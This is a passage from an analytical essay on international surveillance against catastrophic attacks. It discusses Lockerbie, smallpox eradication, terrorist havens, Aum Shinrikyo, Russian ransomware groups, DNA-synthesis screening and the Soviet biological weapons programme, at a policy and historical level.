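The airline model is based on a real case, the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. Kunreuther and Heal write that somebody checked in the bomb on another airline, which transferred it to Pan Am, and that this one attack was enough to put Pan Am out of business. According to Heal and colleagues, the bag was in a container of transferred luggage, and investigators identified it only after considerable forensic work.

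The bag's origin is less certain than these accounts suggest. The Scottish court that sat in the Netherlands concluded in 2001 that an unaccompanied suitcase left Malta on an Air Malta flight and was transferred at Frankfurt to a Pan Am feeder flight to London. But the prosecution could not explain how anybody had got it aboard in Malta, and the judges called this a major difficulty for its case. Some critics of the verdict think somebody put the bomb into the container at Heathrow instead. The court's finding fits the model well, but if the critics are right, the bombing is an example of poor security at one airport and provides little evidence about how risk spreads between airlines.

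Even on the court's account, Pan Am had some means of protecting itself, because an airline can search the bags that other airlines hand over. In 1992 an American jury found it guilty of wilful misconduct over its security. A state can likewise search cargo at its own border, but neither kind of search would be likely to find a virus in a passenger who feels well.

The bombing also shows why governments could not rely on making careless neighbours pay compensation. Kunreuther and Heal point out that making an airline liable for damage caused by bags it failed to check would solve the problem, but that it is often hard to prove whose bag exploded. It could be harder still to prove which country an engineered virus came from, especially if that country's government wanted to hide its origin.

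### Where states differ from airlines

Identical participants always end up making the same choice in this model, but the cost of surveillance differs a lot between real states. Kunreuther and Heal show that when costs differ, one participant may protect itself while the other does not. With their numbers, this happens if one state's cost is below 80 and the other's is above 100. The state with the high cost might be a democracy that would have to amend its constitution. A dictatorship might have a low cost, or even a negative one, because it wants the cameras anyway to watch its opponents. The governments that are easiest to persuade may therefore be those whose citizens have the most to fear from the system.

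A large population also gives a country more reason to go first. A country with a billion people has more potential attackers than one with a million, so its own p is higher, and it has more people to lose. It therefore keeps more of the benefit of its own surveillance. A very small country has less reason to go first, since nearly all the danger it faces comes from elsewhere.

Unlike bags, attackers may also move to another target. Kunreuther and Heal use burglar alarms as a contrasting case. A visible alarm sends the burglar to another house, so each new alarm makes the unprotected houses more likely targets and gives their owners a stronger reason to buy one. Surveillance might have the same effect with bombs. The effect would be weaker with a pandemic, because an attacker who moves to a neighbouring country can still infect the one he left.

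The most serious difference is that every airline in the model wants to be rid of its own bombs, while a government with a secret weapons programme regards the dangerous work on its territory as an asset. That asset may become more valuable to the government if its rivals give up theirs, so no amount of tipping will persuade that government to take part.

### The eradication of smallpox

Countries faced a similar problem when they tried to eradicate smallpox, because eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that one country's failure is enough to prevent it. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004) describes two ways eradication can fail even if the world as a whole would gain. In the first, every country would eliminate the disease once the others had, so each needs only assurance that the others will. In the second, the last country would still rather not, so somebody has to enforce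 the agreement, which the World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to do. Barrett concludes in *Global Disease Eradication* that eradication will generally need strong international institutions.

Smallpox looked like an easy case. Barrett estimates that about $100 million of international money saved the world $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those savings were worth $45 billion, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) puts the ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1. That ratio leaves out the roughly $200 million that infected countries spent themselves, but it is still about 150 to 1 if all of that is counted as an extra cost. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, mainly on vaccination, so it would have gained even if it had paid the entire international bill itself.

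The campaign nevertheless came close to failing. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, approved it in 1959 but provided hardly any money. Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts spending in the early 1960s at around $0.5 million a year, when vaccinating everyone in the infected areas would have cost nearly $100 million. For several years, the only full-time staff at headquarters were a medical officer and a secretary. In 1966 the Assembly agreed, by a very narrow margin, to spend $2.4 million a year. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute, and partly because no group of voters had a strong interest in eradication, although nobody opposed it.

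Lack of capacity was a major reason infected countries failed to eliminate smallpox. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, for an extra cost of only about $17 million, but it had tried to eliminate the disease and failed. Its vaccinators had quotas to fill, so they vaccinated some schoolchildren repeatedly and missed children who were not at school. Barrett concludes that India and many other poor countries lacked technical and managerial expertise rather than an incentive. However, *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history that WHO published in 1988, attributes slow national action "often" to inertia and only "sometimes" to a lack of resources, which suggests that governments were often not fully convinced.

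Ethiopia was unconvinced by the smallpox programme and lacked the means to carry it out. It was the last infected country to join, in 1971. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, another chapter of the history, malaria workers had opposed a smallpox programme because they feared it would interfere with their own. The local form of smallpox was also mild, and the government had worse diseases to deal with. Fewer than a hundred people did most of the early work, largely on foot and by mule, during a civil war. A new government later gave more support, and WHO sent more people and equipment after Asia was free of the disease. Ethiopia had its last case in August 1976.

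Somalia is the best example of an unwilling state. *Somalia and Djibouti*, from the same history, describes how Somali officials hid outbreaks in 1976, when WHO was almost ready to announce that smallpox was gone. They did not want Somalia to be known as the last infected country, especially not after Ethiopia, with which it was close to war. Guerrillas bound for Ethiopia were also training near the border. Officials reported 34 hospital cases for 1976, but an unofficial register contained more than 500. They kept WHO's experts away from outbreaks and demanded $2 million to allow a national search. WHO thought this exorbitant and offered $350,000.

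The Somali government eventually gave way. A premature announcement of worldwide success would have made the hidden cases even more embarrassing, and WHO officials privately agreed on the terms of a search with its representative. After full cooperation began in March 1977, searchers found more than 3,000 cases, the last of which occurred that October. WHO spent about $2.2 million in Somalia that year, slightly more than the sum it had refused to pay.

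WHO could not compel anyone to cooperate with its campaign to eradicate smallpox. It had money, vaccine, a staff that grew to more than a hundred, and officials who were prepared to bypass a health minister and appeal to the head of state. That was enough for smallpox, because every government wanted the disease gone and its distinctive rash made it unusually easy to find. A preventive surveillance system would have to find people who are hiding, and its officers would see many other things that governments want to keep private.

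Smallpox eradication also differs from surveillance financially, because it let countries stop vaccinating. The money they saved, which Barrett calls a dividend, gave rich countries a selfish reason to pay for eradication in poor ones. Surveillance would bring no such saving unless somebody found a good defence against the weapon. Until then, donors would have to keep paying for other countries' systems, perhaps permanently. The smallpox campaign is therefore an encouraging precedent for governments that need help, but it probably makes financing surveillance look easier than it would be.

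### Whether agreements bind only careful states

Some critics argue that international controls restrict states that were already careful but not reckless ones. Lasers, for example, can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. If governments banned the method, commercial nuclear companies would obey and North Korea would not, so a larger share of the remaining work would be on weapons. A surveillance agreement might have a similar effect if careful states burdened their own vaccine researchers with controls while dangerous laboratories elsewhere carried on.

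This is a good argument against broad bans on technologies that also have protective uses. It is less convincing against monitoring private plotters, because careful states have plotters of their own to stop. Careful states can also refuse to go first. In the two-state example, A could promise to pay 95 only if B does the same, and would then not risk ending up with 295. But a few holdouts can block the whole agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 and still has not taken effect, because 44 named states must all ratify it first.

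States outside an agreement are not all reckless, and some that look reckless will change. An observer might have given up on Ethiopia in 1970, when it had no smallpox eradication programme, and would have had even more reason to give up on Somalia in 1976. Both became free of smallpox within a few years because other countries supplied money and staff and kept asking them to take part. An agreement can also give states a reason to join. Heal and colleagues suggest that airlines could refuse transferred bags from any airline that does not screen them. Member states could similarly share warnings, vaccines and laboratory equipment only with each other before considering harsher measures such as sanctions.

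None of this would do much about a government that wants the weapon for itself. Somalia's officials hid an outbreak, but they had no use for the virus. A government that wanted the virus might still join and even appear to be a model member. The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox eradication campaign and donated vaccine for it while secretly developing the virus as a weapon.

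## What a haven provides and how much it matters

The five semi-skilled people in Bostrom's example need a year to make their pathogen. A haven would let them spend that year working without much fear of arrest. How much the haven helps depends on what it supplies and on whether they could have got the same things at home.

### What counts as a haven

Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, count a place as a haven when a group can train, recruit, raise money and communicate there with little fear of counterterrorist action. They call a place where the group regularly carries out attacks an area of operations instead, because soldiers and police will come after the group there. A sleeper cell in a rented flat has no haven either, because its safety depends on going unnoticed rather than on the government's policy or weakness.

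This can happen in four ways:

- The government does not control the territory. The Islamic State lost two leaders in 2022, but its core in Syria and Iraq kept its networks of smugglers and fighters in what the US State Department, quoted by The Washington Institute, calls "ungoverned, under-governed, and ill-governed physical areas".
- The government tolerates the group. It knows roughly who is there and leaves them alone, perhaps because they threaten only foreigners.
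- The government protects the group with money, training or warnings.
- The government merely has looser rules. The work is legal there, or needs no licence, so the police have no reason to interfere.

Arsenault and Bacon sort havens by whether the government wants to remove the group sheltering there and whether it could. They call a haven "contested" if the government wants to remove the group but can't, "government-sponsored" if it could but doesn't want to, and "government-enabled" if it neither wants to nor can. This scheme does not cover havens created by looser laws, because a government that is willing and able to act may still leave people alone if they are breaking no law.

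A government can give one group a haven while fighting another. According to the State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2023*, Afghanistan's Taliban government enabled members of the Pakistani Taliban while carrying out operations against the local branch of the Islamic State, which it saw as its main threat. A list of haven countries would therefore be a poor guide to where a particular group could operate safely.

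Havens are also much easier to create than to remove. The Pakistani army supported Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, as a weapon against India. By 2014 the group had a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, schools, ambulances and its own sources of money abroad. It recruited in the same districts as the army, and some former officers had joined it. Arsenault and Bacon thought the army could no longer easily get rid of the group, even in the unlikely event that it wanted to. A government that shelters dangerous people may therefore be unable to keep a promise to expel them later.

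### What a small group would need

Havens are useful to terrorists. Arsenault and Bacon report that at least 39 of the 58 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations had one. Havens also helped the Red Army Faction, which seldom had more than a few dozen members, survive for nearly three decades in West Germany. But most of these groups wanted to fight for years, whereas catastrophic misuse might take only one success. The table compares the needs of such groups with those of a few people trying to make a pathogen in secret.

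| What a haven can supply | Use to a lasting armed group | Use to a few people making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | It can recover from setbacks and choose when to attack | Great, if the work takes a year |
| Space | It can run training camps | Modest, because they need privacy more than land |
| Recruits | It has to replace its losses | Small, unless they lack a skill or somebody has doubts |
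| Materials | It can store arms and collect money | Depends on local suppliers |
| Immunity from arrest | Its leaders can stay in charge for years | Great before the release, and much less afterwards |

Time and immunity from arrest are therefore the most valuable things a haven provides. Immunity gives people time, because those who don't expect the police can fail and try again.

Ungoverned territory offers both, but it may be a bad place for technical work. Al-Qaida tried to set up a haven in Somalia in the early 1990s, and Brookings' *Eliminating terrorist safe havens* describes how disputes with stronger local militias and interventions by Ethiopia repeatedly thwarted the attempt. Foreigners are conspicuous where few other foreigners live, and the weakest states lack banks and transport. Arsenault and Bacon cite scholars who think terrorists do better in weak but functioning states,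 such as Kenya and Pakistan. A laboratory has the same problems and also needs reliable electricity and deliveries. The most useful haven for a small technical group is probably a country where infrastructure and services mostly work and nobody is looking for such groups.

Kittner (2007), in *The Role of Safe Havens in Islamist Terrorism*, argues that a haven requires suitable geography, weak governance, a history of corruption and violence, and poverty. The theory concerns Islamist networks, and applying it to other kinds of plotters would be risky. Arsenault and Bacon note that Basque separatists long found a haven in France, which was neither poor nor weakly governed.

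### Where al-Qaida prepared the attacks of September 2001

The best-known dispute about havens concerns Afghanistan, where the Taliban sheltered al-Qaida before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorist centre, challenged the usual account in a newspaper column in September 2009. In a passage reposted by the blog Technoccult, he writes that the most important preparations took place in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools rather than in Afghan training camps. He argues that even very deadly terrorism needs few recruits, so an organization can manage without large camps. In an extract quoted by Schneier (2009), in *Terrorist Havens*, he adds that the internet had made terrorist groups less dependent on any headquarters. He ends the column, reprinted as Pillar (2010), *The changing reality of havens for terrorist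 groups*, by asking only that anyone who wanted to expand the war in Afghanistan first show that a haven there would significantly increase the danger to the United States.

In *Challenging the Terrorist Safe Haven Myth*, Zenko and Wolf tried to support a similar view with figures. They counted 335 Americans killed by terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, 51 of them in the United States. Iraq and Afghanistan, both combat zones, had the most deaths. Of the eight countries with the next most deaths, only three were havens. They also found that every successful jihadist attack in the United States in that period was homegrown.

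The count of deaths abroad is weak evidence because it records where people died, not where the attack was planned. On Arsenault and Bacon's definition, a haven is a place where a group mostly does not carry out attacks. The deaths of September 2001 would have counted against the importance of the Afghan haven, since nearly all occurred in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania. The finding about homegrown attacks is more relevant, but it could mean either that havens matter little or that years of pressure on them have stopped the larger plots. Poplin (2015), in *Safe Havens Still Matter*, prefers the second explanation. He divides attacks into those that a group directs, those that returning fighters organize among themselves, and those that propaganda inspires. He thinks havens matter most for directed attacks, which are rare but the most destructive.

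The most convincing reply to Pillar concerns what happened to the hijackers in Afghanistan. Hegghammer recounts in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that members of the Hamburg cell, which supplied the plot's leading pilots, went there to train for the war in Chechnya, and that al-Qaida drew them into its plan to attack the United States after they arrived. *The Importance of Training Camps*, by bjulrich, quotes at length from the fuller account of the camps in Hegghammer's book on Saudi jihadists. Hardship made the recruits loyal to one another, instructors taught them to hate the United States, and al-Qaida could plan "with virtually no outside interference". Almost all of the 197 Saudi recruits in Hegghammer's study had travelled to Afghanistan intending to fight in more limited wars.

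Pillar was right about where the plotters did their practical work, but without Afghanistan there might have been no pilots willing to carry out the attack. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what was hard to replace. Flight schools were easy to find, but educated men who spoke European languages and would kill themselves on command were scarcer, and the camps produced some of them.

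This makes havens less important to Bostrom's problem, but they still matter. He assumes that several thousand people are already willing to destroy civilization, and they would not need persuading. A lone attacker who has both the will and the skill gains little from a training camp. But if nobody has both, someone has to bring willing and skilled people together or persuade skilled people to take part. Arsenault and Bacon point out that trust is much easier to build face to face than over the internet, so a place where a group can spend months together without interruption is then very useful.

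### Evidence from plots and failed states

Hegghammer tested the effect of foreign experience more systematically. He combined other researchers' lists of jihadist plots in North America, Western Europe and Australia from 1990 to 2010, leaving out poorly documented cases. The combined list had 106 plots and 401 plotters, at least 107 of whom had trained or fought abroad. He estimated from scattered reports that about 945 people had left the West to fight elsewhere, so at most one in nine came back to attack.

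The returning minority seems to have been more dangerous than other plotters:

| | Plots | Reached execution | Killed somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one veteran of foreign fighting | 49 | 14 (29%) | 8 (16%) |
| Without a veteran | 57 | 10 (18%) | 4 (7%) |

Plots that included a veteran were roughly twice as likely to kill. However, this result comes from only 12 deadly plots. If Hegghammer had misclassified two of the eight that included veterans, the difference would almost disappear. Veterans may also have joined plots that were already more serious.

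*How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* finds the opposite for the American cases in the same dataset. Plots with a returnee were less likely to succeed, possibly because the police were already watching people who had fought abroad. *Sometimes they come back* finds the same with data up to 2017. The American sample is small too (32 plots in Hegghammer's original data), but the explanation is plausible. People learn something during a stay in a haven, but the stay also makes them suspects if somebody at home knows where they have been.

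Studies seem to disagree about whether state failure increases terrorism. Piazza (2008), in *Incubators of Terror*, examined 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that states with chronic failures were more likely to host groups that commit transnational attacks. Coggins (2015), in *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?*, examined 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failed and failing states were not especially prone to terrorism, but those at war or in political collapse were. *State Failure and Transnational Terrorism*, which covers 1995 to 2013, separates attacks by where the attackers came from. It finds that failed states had more transnational terrorism by their own citizens at home, but did not send terrorists across borders or attract foreign ones.

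Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "transnational". If a local gunman kills a foreign aid worker, the attack can count as transnational even though nobody crossed a border to carry it out. For catastrophic misuse, the more relevant question is whether foreigners go to failed states to work undisturbed, and the last of these studies suggests that they seldom do. But none of the studies measures where people plan attacks. The Hamburg cell's months in Afghanistan would hardly affect the figures, because its members were not Afghans and did not attack anyone there.

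### Aum Shinrikyo in four countries

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the closest real case to the hypothetical plot spread over three countries. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800, according to The Japan Times (2020). By then the cult had operated or sought weapons in Japan, Russia, Australia and central Africa.

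Japan was Aum's main base. The government had recognized the cult as a religious organization in 1989, and ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan’s Aum Shinrikyo* explains that this status gave it considerable protection from official interference. In June 1994 the cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and for months the police treated a local resident as their main suspect. Late that year, investigators found traces of sarin in soil near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day 1995. The Tokyo police planned a large raid for 22 March. The cult, which had members in the police and the armed forces, learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway on 20 March.

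Russian officials saw Aum as a fast-growing foreign religion. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports a staff investigation of the cult's activities abroad. The Russian justice ministry registered Aum in June 1992, and a state radio station sold it an hour of airtime a day. Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of its leaders, visited Russia 21 times. He helped to buy a military-type helicopter, and his papers included the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" Parents of Russian members sued the cult, and the ministry annulled its registration in July 1994 on technical grounds, but Moscow's city justice department registered it again within weeks. The secretary of Russia's Security Council admitted that he had met Aum officials. He said that they had duped him, and that neither the foreign ministry nor the intelligence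 service had warned him. Ukraine ignored the cult's application for recognition, and Belarus rejected one.

In 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo used a front company to buy a remote 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, arrived that September with 24 followers. Customs officers found hazardous chemicals in the party's luggage, a court fined two members, and Australia later refused to let some of the group return. Australian police found evidence only after the Tokyo attack that the cult had tested a nerve agent on the farm.

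In 1992 Asahara had also taken about 40 followers to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), ostensibly to give medical help. They apparently hoped to bring back the Ebola virus, but there is no good evidence that they did. Aum had bought equipment and trained a pilot in the United States, yet American agencies knew very little about the cult. A senior official told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen", even though the cult had over $1 billion and perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide.

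If these governments had shared what they knew, someone might have connected the luggage in Perth with the soil in Japan. But by the end of 1994 the Japanese police already had enough to act on and the power to search the compound. Aum's most important haven was Japan itself, a rich, orderly country whose capable police were reluctant to investigate a religion. Aum got recruits, a helicopter and an isolated test site from havens abroad, but it made its weapons in Japan. The case therefore supports monitoring within participating countries, and closer contact between their police forces, at least as much as worries about countries outside the system.

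### Ransomware groups in Russia

Ransomware groups break into computers, lock or steal the data and demand money. They are probably the best-measured users of a haven today, because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency and anyone can inspect the transaction record. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, estimated that about 74 per cent of ransomware revenue in 2021 went to groups with probable links to Russia. By its count, all ransomware groups received about $1.25 billion in 2023, and between $800 million and $900 million in each of the next two years. The groups claimed many more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of victims paid.

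Russia could arrest these people if it wanted to. In January 2022 its security service detained 14 alleged members of the REvil group after American requests. A court gave four of them prison sentences in 2024. In June 2025 another four received five-year sentences but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody. Most Russian suspects never reach court, and the constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

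Other governments have had to work around the haven. In February 2024 police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active group. Israel arrested one of the group's alleged programmers and extradited him to the United States in March 2025. During 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned two Russian companies, Zservers and Media Land, which rented computers to criminals. Arrests abroad do not always lead to extradition, though. In January 2026 France exchanged a Russian basketball player, wanted by the United States on ransomware charges he denied, for a French researcher imprisoned in Russia.

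The UN cybercrime convention is unlikely to end this arrangement. Russia proposed the treaty and has signed it, but it takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. Even then, a government may refuse to extradite its own citizens as long as it passes the case to its own prosecutors when asked. If the government does not want a conviction, its prosecutors can report that they lack evidence.

For catastrophic misuse, the most important feature of this haven is that the damage falls on foreigners. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if it appears to be Russian, because the police would probably act against a group that attacked Russian hospitals. Arsenault and Bacon describe the same bargain with terrorists, whose hosts have little reason to confront a group that threatens only another government. A pathogen that spreads worldwide would break this bargain because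 it would also threaten the host country. A government would knowingly shelter people making one only if it were very confident in its own vaccine or as reckless as they were.

A host government might not know what its guests are planning, however. The Taliban had their own aims, and many of them were unhappy about sheltering bin Laden, as bjulrich notes. A government may think it is protecting a militia, a religious sect or some useful computer criminals, and not ask what a few of them are doing. Self-interest makes a government unlikely to protect a pandemic plot deliberately, but it does less to prevent a government from carelessly tolerating one. Self-interest is also a weaker deterrent to sheltering people with city-destroying bombs, because the host can reasonably hope that they will use them elsewhere.

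### Looser rules and synthetic DNA

A country can have looser rules even if its police are excellent and its government sincerely opposes terrorism. The trade in synthetic DNA is an example. Companies make DNA to order for researchers all over the world, and many check both the customer and the requested sequence for signs of danger. Most of this screening began voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agreed to common checks, but companies don't have to join.

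National rules differ, and some are unsettled. In 2024 the US government decided that researchers with federal money should buy only from companies that screen. This gave sellers a strong commercial reason to screen, but it did not bind those who served only private customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. At the start of 2026, neither American nor British law required every seller to screen.

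Unlike a fugitive, a customer can use a haven without travelling there, by having a parcel sent. Looser rules in one country can therefore weaken stricter rules in another, and openly released AI models cross borders even more easily than parcels. Lawmakers can partly address this by applying a screening rule to everyone who sells to customers in their country, wherever the seller is based, so that a foreign company has to screen or lose the market. States have the power to legislate for conduct abroad in this way, and customs officers can enforce some of the rule at the border. It does not help when the buyer and the seller are both in countries without such a rule.

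Havens created by looser rules are probably the easiest to close. Screening costs little compared with mass surveillance, doesn't intrude on people's homes and affects fairly few firms, so governments that would never accept a High-tech Panopticon might accept it. A missing rule may also do more harm than a missing police force, because a plotter who would never move to a war zone may be willing to use a website.

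### Whether attackers move

The forecast that one uncovered country defeats surveillance relies on displacement, in which forbidden activity moves from a monitored place to an unmonitored one. The best-known measurements, however, are of changes in method. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, tracking several kinds of attack together to see whether a fall in one accompanied a rise in another. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

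Terrorists thus respond to obstacles, which is consistent with Bostrom's warning about people who "shop around". But choosing another target is much easier than emigrating. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping keeps his friends, his language and his supply of weapons. If he moves to another country, he may lose all three and be easier to notice. In a 2006 paper, Enders and Sandler found that attacks had shifted towards the Middle East and Asia after September 2001, but they saw no general shift from rich countries to poor ones. That paper covers where terrorists strike, whereas a pathogen's makers would care mainly about where they could work.

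Research on ordinary crime also suggests that preventing crime in one place often doesn't displace it to another. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime prevention and found signs of displacement in about a quarter of their observations. About as often, crime fell in neighbouring areas too. However, most burglars are opportunists, and members of the apocalyptic residual would presumably be more persistent.

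Hegghammer's data are more relevant because they cover people who crossed borders. He counted 945 foreign fighters and about 300 militants who plotted attacks at home without first going abroad. Roughly three quarters of the total moved, far more than the tenth assumed in the earlier arithmetic. But few of them left to escape the police or prepare a later attack. Of the 107 who came back to attack, only two had clearly said they went abroad to train for it, while 45 had wanted to join a foreign war. Hegghammer thinks most of the foreign fighters went because they, and the clerics they respected, considered fighting in a war zone more legitimate than killing civilians in the West.

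Movement also became less common as travel became harder. There were about eleven foreign fighters for every homegrown plotter in the 1990s, but three for every one in the 2000s. Hegghammer attributes this drop partly to tighter travel controls and partly to preachers who had begun to encourage attacks at home. At least 13 plotters turned to domestic attacks after hoping or trying to fight abroad. Stopping people at the border can therefore leave a committed attacker in the monitored country, which helps only if the monitoring there is good.

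None of these studies covers people with laboratory skills who are looking for somewhere to build a weapon, so the share who would move is a guess. Under the same assumptions as before, with 95 per cent of humanity under surveillance, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 39 per cent if one in a hundred of the attackers under surveillance moves to a haven, and 99 per cent if half do.

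## Weapons programmes run by states

A government that wants a weapon could build it at home, even in the most closely watched country in the world, because it already controls the police, the customs service and the cameras. Private attackers who want to escape surveillance have to hide, move abroad or find a protector.

### How a government exempts itself

Suppose a government that runs the High-tech Panopticon decides to make a pathogen for war. The software will flag its scientists as soon as they handle dangerous cultures. An officer will then find their address on a list of authorized laboratories and close the alert, which is how the system is designed to work. Any country that develops vaccines or studies defences against biological attack needs such a list, so the officer cannot tell from the listing what the work is for. The government decides both the purpose of the work and what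 to tell the officer about it.

The monitoring would then help to keep the programme secret. A freedom tag records whom its wearer meets and what she types, so a technician who wanted to warn a journalist or a foreign embassy would have little chance of doing so unseen. Neighbouring countries would therefore lose employees who might have told them about the programme, in addition to some information they would lose if the government merely declined to monitor its people.

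In this argument a government is a single actor, but some governments are more divided. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969 and soon afterwards ordered the destruction of the country's toxins as well. CIA employees kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin anyway, and a Senate committee made this public in 1975. A legislature that can question officials under oath may therefore catch an exemption, although in this case it took about five years. The discovery depended on the committee's independence, which a government does not create by installing cameras.

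Suppose that surveillance covers the whole world and stops every private attacker, but that ten governments run exempt programmes, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe through use, theft or accident. The yearly risk is then about 1 per cent, the same as from leaving 10 million people unwatched in the earlier calculation. If each programme's chance is 1 per cent, the yearly risk is 9.6 per cent and the ten-year risk is 63 per cent. Whatever the true figures, better monitoring of private citizens would hardly reduce this risk, except by making theft harder.

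### Safe first strike

Governments may also use such weapons openly, for reasons that would seem sensible to ordinary people in their position. Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario is an example. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find the other's missile submarines, and strategists believe this made war less likely. In Bostrom's scenario, the submarines can be tracked, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area, and missile launches are so hard to detect that nobody can fire back on warning.

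A simple calculation shows why such a world would be dangerous. Let D be a country's loss if its rival strikes first, and S its loss if it strikes first itself. If its leaders think the rival will attack with probability p, waiting costs them pD on average, while striking costs S. They do better by striking once

p > S/D.

When the rival can retaliate, S is nearly as large as D, so even very frightened leaders wait. If D is 100 and S has fallen to 5, a suspicion of just over 5 per cent is enough for them to attack. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid.

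The danger here comes from incentives that would tempt normal leaders to strike first, so it does not depend on anyone in the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom points out that a few states able to launch a first strike would be much less alarming if only one in a million actors in their position would do so. He concludes that perfect control within each state's borders would not solve the problem. He also suggests that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or artificial intelligence might one day create similar incentives.

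Better domestic surveillance might help states verify arms-reduction treaties, but Bostrom concedes that it could equally well create or aggravate conflicts between them. For example, if a government stopped every leak, its rival could no longer tell whether it was preparing an attack, and p in the formula would rise. Giving the rival's inspectors access to some of the recordings might lower p.

Warning a government about a dangerous technology may also lead the government to build it. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, which eventually led to the Manhattan Project. A surveillance system that detected a new method of mass killing early would likewise alert a government to it, and someone in the defence ministry would probably ask whether a rival had it too.

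### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely for decades while running a biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has undertaken.

The Soviet military began work on biological weapons in about 1928, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. By the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that the high command considered closing it. It was saved by Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge, who believed in biological warfare, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov seems to have been more interested in modern biology, which Stalin and Khrushchev had crippled by backing the agronomist Trofim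 Lysenko against the geneticists. He is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists gave him a similar account of Ovchinnikov's motives.

A secret decree started the new Soviet biological weapons programme in 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but provides no inspectors. The convention took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet programme grew throughout the following decade. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, it included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. One of them, at Stepnogorsk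 in Kazakhstan, could have produced an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

Much of this work went on inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The cover was plausible because vaccine and weapons factories use similar equipment, and the ministries of health and agriculture had real reasons to study disease. The government also kept the programme more secret than its nuclear weapons, which, unlike biological weapons, were legal. Few people knew of it, even within the General Staff.

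The KGB justified the programme to its workers by telling them that the United States was still making biological weapons. All the former scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings where officers said this. Some found the briefings crude, but others probably believed them. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the claim was false, because foreign journalists had watched the Americans destroy their stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial, and Moscow was not reassured. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money.

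### Smallpox as a weapon

The Soviet Union was even more duplicitous about smallpox. While it donated well over a billion doses of vaccine to the eradication campaign, its army tested the virus as a weapon on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Once, the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist who took the disease home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates this outbreak to 1972 and says the scientist infected 11 other people, five of whom died. An earlier study that he edited with Jonathan Tucker gives the year as 1971, with ten cases and three deaths.

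Eradication made smallpox more valuable as a weapon. While countries were still vaccinating, an attack would have met a largely protected population. After the last natural case in 1977, governments soon stopped vaccinating the public, so each year more people grew up without immunity. Ending vaccination saved other countries money, but it also gave an advantage to the Soviet Union, the only state known to have kept a large stock of the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that the Soviet military had about 20 tons in store.

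WHO's searchers could find people with rashes in remote Somali villages, but they had no way to inspect a Soviet military institute and no particular reason to suspect the Soviet Union, their largest donor of vaccine.

### What surveillance saw at Sverdlovsk

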